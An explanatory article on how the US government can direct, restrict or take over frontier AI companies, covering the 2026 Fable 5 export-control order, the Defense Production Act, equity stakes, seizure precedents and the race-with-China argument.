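# The State's Role in Governing Frontier AI: Competing Views on Government Control and the Security Agencies

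## Who should control the most capable AI systems

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These programs can write software, analyse documents, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A few companies build them. In the United States they are mainly Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in China they include DeepSeek. A company trains a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through an artificial neural network on specialized chips. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the network, called weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough chips can run the model without having paid to train it.

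People disagree about how far governments should direct or take over the development of frontier AI, and how far they should test and use the systems. They disagree especially about what role military and intelligence agencies should have. Most of the debate is American because most of the companies developing these systems are American.

### Why governments care

Cyber attack is the most concrete worry. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws in software and works out how to exploit them. By June the company had counted thousands of such flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic gave only a handful of critical-infrastructure providers access to the model and committed $100 million to helping them repair their systems. Even so, reports soon emerged that unauthorized users had gained access, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*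 recounts.

An AI system that can find weaknesses in computer networks is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and states both attack and defend networks. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. US policy treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

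The case based on biological weapons is more speculative than the cyber case because it concerns what models could do, whereas the cyber case rests on a model that people have already used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that models could pass on the practical knowledge that specialists gain in the lab, make pathogens easier to design, and connect to increasingly automated laboratories. The Cairo Review counts this among the capabilities most likely to prompt the state to get involved.

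The most capable AI systems are also a source of conventional military and economic power. Armed forces want AI for logistics, early warning, targeting and cyber operations, and a military that comes to depend on a model will want a guarantee that nobody can switch it off. AI companies matter to the wider economy through their contracts for chips, electricity and cloud computing, and through their hundreds of millions of users.

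The Cairo Review concludes from the Mythos decision that a company that calls its own model too consequential for an ordinary launch has already conceded the premise of state control. But Anthropic conceded only that someone should restrict the model, which could be an auditor, a civilian regulator, an intelligence agency or the company itself.

### Four powers

"Control" of a frontier model covers at least four separate powers:

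- Starting and stopping training. In practice this belongs to whoever has the chips, the electricity and the staff.
- Holding the weights. The holder can run the model, alter it, lock it away or give it to the world.
- Approving release. Somebody decides whether people outside the developer may use the model, which people, and when.
- Deciding permitted uses. Somebody sets the rules on what customers may do with the model, including customers with armies.

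Unlike the other three powers, control of the weights can be given up without passing to anyone else. When DeepSeek published its model's weights in January 2025, it gave up the power to withdraw the model, and no government acquired that power, because copies were already in circulation. For a closed model, all four powers remain, and different bodies can hold them.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using its model Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that the government acted because officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it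 had reviewed found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, so most of what the public knows about the danger comes from Anthropic, which disputed it.

The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. DW reports that Anthropic first agreed to conditions, including to actively look for and address security problems.

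For eighteen days, the Commerce Department had power over release, while Anthropic still held the weights and ran its own training. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had fought the company over permitted uses, because Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amazon's cloud business also influenced events, reportedly by alerting officials to the jailbreak.

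The US government evidently had more power over the release of AI models than it appeared to have in April, when Just Security argued that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. Two months later, the US government pulled a released model out of circulation. The most likely legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, was a 2018 export-control statute that lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials had used such letters fairly often for chip sales to China, but never this broadly. Nobody had written down when the government would use this power over model releases or how a company could contest it.

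### The range of arrangements

Under company self-regulation, each developer sets its own tests and danger thresholds and decides when a model is ready. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president favours working with the companies over regulating them. Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank, goes further in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rejecting both political control of the technology and public ownership.

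Under outside audits, the company still makes every decision, but a hired auditor examines how it does so. Six companies have agreed to such audits under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have promised to hire auditors by 31 December.

Civilian law would give a regulator, answerable to legislators and courts, the power to demand tests or delay a release. People inside and outside the industry support some version of this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, at about the time that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan bill. In its statement objecting to the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block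 unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Both companies want rules they can read in advance, but that doesn't mean they want strict ones.

Under secret testing, the security agencies examine new models and keep their methods and results classified. The Trump administration chose a voluntary version in a June 2026 executive order. Some AI policy advocates accept the testing but object to the secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), for example, urged the president to publish the rules.

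Soft nationalization means that the state gains more control over companies through law, contracts and pressure, without owning them. Hardly anyone campaigns for it under that name, but defence and intelligence officials who want assured access to the best models push policy towards it. President Trump has shown interest in public shareholdings in the leading companies, which could also increase state control, though a large enough stake would make the state their owner.

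The most extreme form of government control is a state-run project, in which the government directs frontier development itself. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take the companies over and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett have made a case for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, reports their proposal but disagrees with it, preferring the state as referee.

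The table sets these arrangements against the four powers. It shows typical cases, and a real country will mix them.

| Arrangement | Training | Weights | Release | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Outside audits | Company | Company | Company, with an auditor looking on | Company |
| Civilian law | Company, perhaps under licence | Company, under security rules | Company, unless a regulator objects | Company, within the law |
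| Secret testing | Company | Company; agencies get early access | Company, after the agencies' tests | Company |
| Soft nationalization | Company, on the state's conditions | Company, often in secure facilities | Company and state together | State can insist on its own uses |
| State-run project | State | State | State | State |

Nationalization, in the strict sense, means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. It can accompany a state-run project, but a government could also direct such a project by contract without taking ownership. Securitization, which can happen with or without nationalization, means moving decisions about a technology from civilian and commercial hands to the security agencies. For example, a state could nationalize an AI company and put a civilian ministry in charge, or it could leave the company entirely in private ownership and let an intelligence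 agency judge which models are dangerous.

The Chinese government exerts extensive control over AI companies without taking them over, a system the Cairo Review calls "state steering". It registers models, allocates computing power, directs procurement and gives firms administrative guidance. These powers give it less reason to seize a company, and seizure might also drive away the engineers who make the company valuable.

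### The American bodies

The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, buys AI for the armed forces, so it negotiates with companies over how its personnel may use it. It can also punish a supplier, as it did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 (the date given by Just Security). The designation is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it bars the firm from certain government systems and contracts.

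The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, spies on foreign communications and networks and helps to protect the government's own. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave its director the new job of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced cyber capabilities as measured by a classified test. The order puts the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of designing the scheme and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The argument for choosing the NSA is that it knows more about breaking into computers than any civilian office, but it also has its own uses for a model that is good at this.

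The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's testing unit and the country's closest equivalent to a civilian examiner of frontier models. Companies submit models to it voluntarily. Its position weakened during 2026. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reports that it also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

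In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force. The director oversees the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president, and until recently had no obvious role in dealing with AI companies. The task force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and competition agency, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Although an intelligence chief leads the task force, its main work so far has been largely civilian. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) describes an effort to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

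### What should happen and what will

Much writing on this subject confuses what governments should do with what they will do. Ackerman and Thierer mainly argue about what governments should do, while the Cairo Review mainly forecasts what they will do. It predicts that American control will grow in stages, from reporting and testing, to conditions on release, to classified work inside the companies. Outright seizure would become a serious option only if all of these failed or a crisis intervened. It also names events that could speed up the process, such as a training run that officials learn about too late or a Chinese breakthrough. None of this shows that the escalation would be good, since people can dread soft nationalization even if they think it likely, or want a state-run project that they think has no chance.

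Judging what should happen requires knowing whether an arrangement would reduce the dangers, whom it would make powerful, and whether anyone inside it could notice a mistake and reverse it. Forecasting what will happen depends more on evidence about incentives, legal precedent and what officials did after the last scare.

Still, the answers affect each other. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, objects to comparisons between AI chips and atomic bombs. Nvidia's sales aside, The Cairo Review takes the objection seriously because governments will treat AI as a weapon if enough company leaders describe it as one. Expectations also shape proposals. Someone who is sure that the security agencies will take charge has good reason to spend less effort on keeping them out and more on making them accountable.

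### Timeline

- October 2023: President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinds Biden's order; DeepSeek publishes its model's weights.
- February 2026: The Department of War designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from general release.
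- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the executive order on classified testing and voluntary early access.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5; it relents on 30 June.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies sign the White House Accord.
- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes the six companies' deadlines for safety teams and outside auditors.

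## How a government can control an AI company without owning it

In 2024 Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, expected the US government to come to control frontier AI through soft nationalization, with officials adding one power after another until regulation became hard to distinguish from a takeover. A well-known prediction at the time was a takeover modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but Cheng and Katzke thought this unlikely.

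### Why Cheng and Katzke expected gradual control

One argument against a takeover is the size of the companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and Nvidia, which a full takeover might also have to include, was worth about $3 trillion. The government could try to take only the AI divisions, but the big technology companies have built their long-term plans around those divisions and would fight to keep them. American policymakers have also tended to prefer private competition since the 1980s. Many of them credit it for the country's lead in AI, so they might think a takeover would put that lead at risk.

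Cheng and Katzke also think the government can get most of what it wants without ownership. It wants to keep the best models away from rivals and have them for its own forces, and it has much less interest in running the commercial side of an AI company. If a rule or contract secures what officials care about, buying the whole company adds expense and lawsuits for little gain.

One list divides the government's levers over an AI company into thirteen groups. Some put officials close to the company's decisions, as inspectors, liaison officers or board members. Others limit what the company may train, whom it may serve and how much computing power it may use. Security measures range from background checks on staff to a switch that a federal agency could use to shut a model down. Financial measures include shareholdings and special taxes. Each group runs from mild to severe measures. For example,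 the government might start by asking a company who its largest customers are and end by making itself the only distributor.

They expect government control to escalate because officials react to events and tend to choose the least drastic package of measures that deals with the latest fear. Three invented scenarios illustrate this. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away leading researchers with enormous salaries, and Washington restricts where key researchers may travel and work. In 2029, after news of Chinese drone swarms, it puts government representatives on company boards and requires permits for advanced chips. The state doesn't buy a company outright until 2035, after a biotech startup finds a technique that makes targeted bioweapons easy to design. The government can afford to buy a startup, so even this scenario doesn't show how it would deal with a company the size of Google.

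The 2024 forecast has held up fairly well. It listed a ban on foreign customers, and the Commerce Department imposed one on Anthropic in June 2026. But the escalation has been less orderly than the scenarios described. The Cairo Review suggests that soft nationalization may advance mostly through improvised responses to crises and less through legislation.

One objection is that "nationalization" is a poor word for the milder levers, since plenty of industries have inspectors and government contracts without being called nationalized. Cheng and Katzke have accepted this. A more serious objection is that when they describe the obstacles to a takeover, they assume the government regards AI as a fairly normal industry. If the president believed that a company was about to build a system far more capable than any human, share prices and lawsuits might not matter much. Cheng and Katzke reply that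 politicians would take perhaps two to five years to become that alarmed, and would try the weaker levers in the meantime. This assumes the technology doesn't advance too quickly for that timeline.

### Which levers the government has used

The table shows how far the US government had gone with the main levers by late 2026.

| Lever | Legal basis | Use on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Demands for information | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Used from 2023; rescinded in January 2025 |
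| Priority orders and compelled contracts | Defense Production Act, Title I | Threatened in February 2026, then apparently dropped |
| Export controls on access to a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Used in June 2026 |
| Security clearances and classification | Executive orders and contract terms | Used for classified government work |
| Secrecy orders on inventions | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | None publicly known |
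| Equity stakes | Negotiated deals | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Utility-style regulation | Would need a new statute | Discussed |
| Government contracts | Procurement law | Used |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title VII of the Act lets the government demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This power covers only information, so an official who learns from a report that a model is dangerous needs some other authority to act.

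Title I is much stronger. It lets the president require a company to fill government orders before anyone else's. An AI company would then have to serve the Pentagon first when computing power is short. Agencies use these priority orders routinely, including for software. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions national defence seems to require. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

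The biggest legal uncertainty is whether the government can demand something a company doesn't already sell. Suppose officials want a model without the developer's rules on how customers may use it. They could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the weights don't change. The company could reply that its rules are part of the service and that no customer gets the model without them. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the sweeping language on allocation gives the government the stronger argument.

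Forcing a company to retrain a model without its safeguards would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the Commerce Department's default rules let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply. Judges have also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. The company could also argue that its training decisions are speech, a First Amendment question the Supreme Court hasn't settled.

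A threat to use the Act can work without the dispute reaching a judge. Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency injunction. The defence secretary threatened Anthropic with the Act in February 2026, but the administration apparently dropped the idea within the week, according to Lawfare.

The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The law firm Haynes Boone notes that agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts during a lapse. Congress then extended the powers only to 30 September 2026. A House bill would add five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. The administration was still invoking the Act in October 2026 to increase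 gas and diesel production, according to CBS News.

### Export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving such technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export") to that person's home country.

Model weights fit this law well because they are technology that someone can copy and carry off. But a chatbot customer never receives the weights, so it is doubtful that the customer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, which Bloomberg published four days later. In it, the Commerce Department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a provision on emerging technologies. Yet the order covered foreigners of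 every nationality, and the letter didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

The essay finds the department's position weak. The department's own earlier rules treated cloud computing as a service outside export control, and didn't count the mere possibility of access to a technology as releasing it. The rules on deemed exports also leave out finished computer programs, even though engineers can, with great effort, work backwards from a program to its underlying code. That exclusion weakens one reply the department might make, that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation.

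Members of Congress seem to have had doubts as well. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. He adds that one could treat a dangerous answer from the model, such as working instructions for a cyber attack, as itself a controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, officials would have to show that the company's filters don't work.

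Export law gives the government no direct power over American customers. Anthropic shut off everyone because it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. A company that checked its customers' identities could obey the same order and keep serving Americans, so better identity checks would weaken the government's ability to use export law to restrict access at home.

### Clearances and secrecy

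The government can classify information that it owns or controls, including work that a company does for it under contract. It normally can't classify what a private company discovers with its own money. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about their design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Congress hasn't passed a similar law for AI.

The government can likewise require security clearances for its own projects, because people need them to see classified material, but not for a company's ordinary research. Clearances matter more as the two kinds of work merge. If a company's best engineers spend part of their time on classified systems, officials gain a say in whom it can hire and promote. Judges have rarely second-guessed the refusal of a clearance since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988.

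Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defence agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order lasts a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. The Act applies only to inventions for which someone has sought a patent, so it doesn't cover the weights and many training methods that AI companies protect by keeping them secret.

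### Shares, utility rules and contracts

The influence a shareholding gives the state depends on the rights attached to the shares. A small stake may bring none, while a "golden share" can carry a veto over major decisions. The federal government was a shareholder as early as 1791, in the First Bank of the United States, and the second Trump administration has revived the practice on a large scale. Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* that it held stakes in 40 companies by November 2026, and regards these as bids for control, unlike past rescues.

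The administration got its stakes because it had something to trade. Intel gave up about a tenth of its shares in exchange for money it was largely due in federal grants. The administration required a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition for letting a Japanese company buy the firm. Frontier AI companies need such deals less, so the government would have to buy their shares, receive them as a gift or find a new way to pressure the companies.

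In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. One proposal was a public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic was not taking part. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the state to own half of each large AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been warning other technology executives of nationalization for six months.

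Utility-style regulation would treat AI companies like electricity suppliers. The state could cap prices, require reliable service and guarantee every customer a basic level of access. Courts have long accepted price caps on utilities if the company can earn a fair return, but Congress would first have to pass a law that put AI companies in this category. *National Security Case for AI* (2024) makes a national-security argument for utility-style rules that would foster competition between suppliers. Price caps and access rules would do little about a dangerous model, though, and a duty to serve all customers might make it harder for a company to withhold one.

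Companies resist contracts less than other forms of control because the government pays them. The government can ask for custom models, secure facilities or engineers who work beside soldiers, and OpenAI has agreed to provide such engineers. A company can in principle refuse the terms, but it may lose more than the contract. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it was designated a supply-chain risk.

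### Why outright seizure is difficult

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. No statute had authorized the seizure, and the majority held that the president's position as commander-in-chief didn't authorize it either. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power five years earlier.

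A president who seized an AI company today would have even less statutory support than Truman had. Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, although Truman didn't follow its procedures. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 1948 clause still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it with physical goods in mind.

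*Youngstown* limits what presidents can do without Congress, so it would do little to protect the owners of an AI company if Congress passed a law to nationalize it. Their main protection would be the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually set this at the market price. The government might still owe compensation if it took only the model's weights, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property.

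The government usually owes no compensation for a regulation that only makes a company less valuable, unless the regulation is extreme. The Constitution therefore makes an AI company expensive for the government to own but fairly cheap to control, which supports Cheng and Katzke's forecast better than any supposed American distaste for state ownership does.

Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that if the companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Compensation would then be a much smaller obstacle to nationalization, because the owners of a bankrupt company have little left for the state to buy.

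The US government has taken over failing companies and companies it needed in wartime. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) traces the wartime cases back to an 1862 law that let the president seize railroads and telegraph lines. Woodrow Wilson took control of the railroads in the First World War. Franklin Roosevelt seized meat-packing and petroleum plants in the Second World War, often because of labour disputes.

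In peacetime, the US government has usually taken over companies because they were collapsing. It created Conrail in 1976 out of bankrupt railroads, took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and rescued General Motors the following year. Sometimes the government has created an enterprise instead of taking over an existing company, as it did with the Manhattan Project. It also built the Alaska Railroad, which it ran until 1985 and then transferred to the state of Alaska.

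Airport security is perhaps the closest peacetime parallel to a takeover of AI on security grounds. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a new federal agency replaced the private contractors who screened passengers. Those contractors supplied labour, which the government could hire directly. A frontier AI company would be harder to replace, because much of its value lies in its model weights and in researchers who are free to resign.

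In April 2026, the Atlantic journalists Matteo Wong and Lila Shroff examined the government's options in *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, drawing on a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars. They considered a full takeover, in which leading researchers would work in secure Pentagon rooms and the military would control the computing power. They concluded that this was very unlikely, partly because of what the government would have to pay. According to Claw Times, they took other options more seriously: utility regulation, a softer form of nationalization through shares and board seats, and emergency powers.

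Most of the examples given of the softer form are closer ties between the government and AI companies. A retired NSA director sits on OpenAI's board, and the Army recruited the first members of a new technology unit from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI. Such ties may well give officials influence over the companies, but the companies also gain influence over the government, and none of these ties gives the state a right to command anything.

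The conclusion could turn out wrong if the government uses emergency powers. Samuel Hammond, an AI policy analyst, told The Atlantic that some kind of nationalization might become imperative if AI displaced so many workers that a handful of companies ran most of the economy. Wong and Shroff also reported, citing one person with knowledge of the discussions, that talk of the Defense Production Act inside the administration had increased after Anthropic announced Mythos.

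### How the state could keep one model off the market

Suppose a company plans to release a new model next week, and officials believe the model would help criminals break into hospital networks. They want the company to hold it back.

Officials would probably begin by asking. Under the June 2026 executive order, companies can volunteer to give the government 30 days of early access, and that would be a natural time to ask. The company could refuse, but it would have nothing to challenge in court if the request was polite. If officials added threats, the company could cite a 2024 Supreme Court decision that government officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech. It would then have to persuade a judge that releasing a model is a kind of speech.

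The government could next make the delay a condition of a federal contract. No company has a right to federal business, so a lawsuit over a lost contract would often fail. The company would have a better case if officials barred it from all government work without following the legal procedure, or did so to punish it for what it had said. A golden share with a veto over releases would be more reliable for the state because the company would have already agreed to the veto, but the share would have to be in place before the crisis.

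An export-control letter is the first step that could force an unwilling company to act. Officials used one against Anthropic in June 2026. According to the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, the company had already refused a request to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak or withdraw the model.

A company in this position could argue that remote access isn't an export. It could also invoke an exception for widely disseminated software if the model were already in wide use. Evidence of unequal treatment would help its case, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

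But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies usually use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company would instead have to show that the department had exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had made a poor decision. Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but the department ended the order a week later, so a court may never rule on whether it was lawful.

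The Defense Production Act might allow an even harsher measure, in which the president uses the allocation power to reserve all of the model's capacity for national defence, leaving none for the public. The first Trump administration set a rough precedent in 2020, when it used the Act to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country. The company could reply that masks were scarce and the government wanted people to use them, whereas here the government would be using a production law to stop production. No court has ruled on such a case. The company would probably have to obey the order while challenging it, because violating the Act carries criminal penalties.

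Seizing the company or its weights would be the last resort. A president who did so without authorization from Congress would face the precedent against such seizures in *Youngstown*, and even with authorization the government would have to compensate the owners. A seizure also might not keep the model from the public for long if the staff left and built a similar one elsewhere.

Congress could instead pass a law defining when the government may block a model's release. The company could still raise constitutional objections, but it would lose most of its arguments that officials were reading old statutes too broadly. It would also know the rules before spending money on training.

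### The free-market objection

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that soft and hard nationalization rest on the same mistaken premise, that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He uses "soft nationalization" mainly for shareholdings and profit-sharing "partnerships", a narrower category than Cheng and Katzke's. He argues that either kind leaves officials deciding which companies and technical approaches deserve to succeed. In a market, this becomes clear as many firms try and fail, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago.

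Thierer also expects politics to corrupt the arrangement. The economist Alfred Kahn observed in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public interest with the health of existing companies. Kahn later ran the board that controlled American airline routes and fares, and found it so captured by the airlines that he helped abolish it. Thierer's more recent example is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its golden share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He warns that officials could put the same kind of pressure on an AI company over its model's answers about politics.

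The best reply to Thierer is that, four days after his article appeared, the Commerce Department took two models away from their users, although Congress had created no licensing system and the state owned no part of Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government resorts to emergency export controls and private pressure because it has no trusted, standard way to assess a model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. If Rasser is right, defeating every proposal for formal control would leave companies exposed to the arbitrary power that Thierer fears.

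The reply also challenges the premise that Thierer attributes to his opponents. Someone can believe that markets should decide nearly everything about AI and still want the state to stop the release of a model that breaks into hospitals' computer systems, because the hospitals never agreed to bear that risk. Thierer himself accepts regulations that apply generally.

His objection remains strong against public shareholdings, because a government that profits from an AI company has a reason to regulate it leniently and hinder its competitors. It is weaker against a safety rule that applies to every model above the same threshold, with published tests and a right of appeal, because such a rule would leave less room for favouritism. But Kahn's problem would remain, since the largest companies could most easily afford the tests and might come to support the rule because it kept smaller competitors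 out.

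## Competition with China as a reason for state control

Free-market arguments like Thierer's are less persuasive to people who see frontier AI mainly as a contest between states. They argue that advanced AI could decide which country is militarily dominant, that a rival, in practice China, is racing to build it, and that private companies can't match a state's resources or keep secrets as well as a state can. They conclude that the state must lead the work. The first two claims are partly right, but the third is doubtful, and the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

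### Testing the four steps

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of decisive military advantage that AI could give a state. With the lesser one, the state could overwhelm its rivals with cyberweapons or drones, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. With the greater one, a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize those nuclear weapons, for example by tracking submarines, finding mobile launchers or shooting down missiles. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

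A small lead could grow into such an advantage if AI systems did AI research without human help. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if research as a whole sped up only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that any of this would overcome nuclear deterrence. He points out that nobody could realistically test a disarming first strike in advance, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random or disconnect control systems from networks. Most contributors to the collection take artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system that can do a wide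 range of important tasks at least as well as people and with some autonomy. Fearon worries more that AGI would help individuals and small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

Fearon's case against a strategic monopoly is convincing, because an attacker who missed a few warheads could lose several cities. But it doesn't rule out the lesser advantage. As Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, leaders also act on what they believe about a technology. A false fear of a disarming strike could therefore still lead one country to attack another's AI projects.

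China is clearly competing in AI, but it is less clear that it is racing for the same thing as the United States. The Cairo Review describes Chinese policy as aimed largely at economic growth, through a programme called "AI Plus" that spreads AI across industry, services and government. In September 2026 President Trump put the American lead at about a year, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, but that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. If the lead is that long, the United States has some time to be careful, though a year would be much less reassuring to someone who expects AI to speed up its own development tenfold.

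The claim about resources is hard to defend. The Manhattan Project consumed 0.4% of US GDP, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". The claim about secrecy is stronger because companies have struggled to keep unauthorized users away from their models, as Anthropic struggled to do with Mythos Preview, and a state can vet staff and guard buildings more strictly.

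But a state project would be hard to hide. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues picture this as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily watch and China could attack. They add that many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Strict vetting would exclude many of the people the project needed.

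Even if the first three steps were sound, the state could respond by guarding model weights, restricting chip exports or buying models for its own forces, while leaving the companies to run the research. It is also unclear whether merging the companies would widen the American lead. The Trump administration has mostly used the race as a reason for the state to keep out. When lawmakers and technology executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump replied that they wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

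### A two-country game

The race argument depends heavily on the idea that it is foolish to hold back when a rival might not. A simple game with invented payoffs shows when this is true. Each country chooses to race or to hold back. Each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, and higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
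| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because each country gains by breaking the promise.

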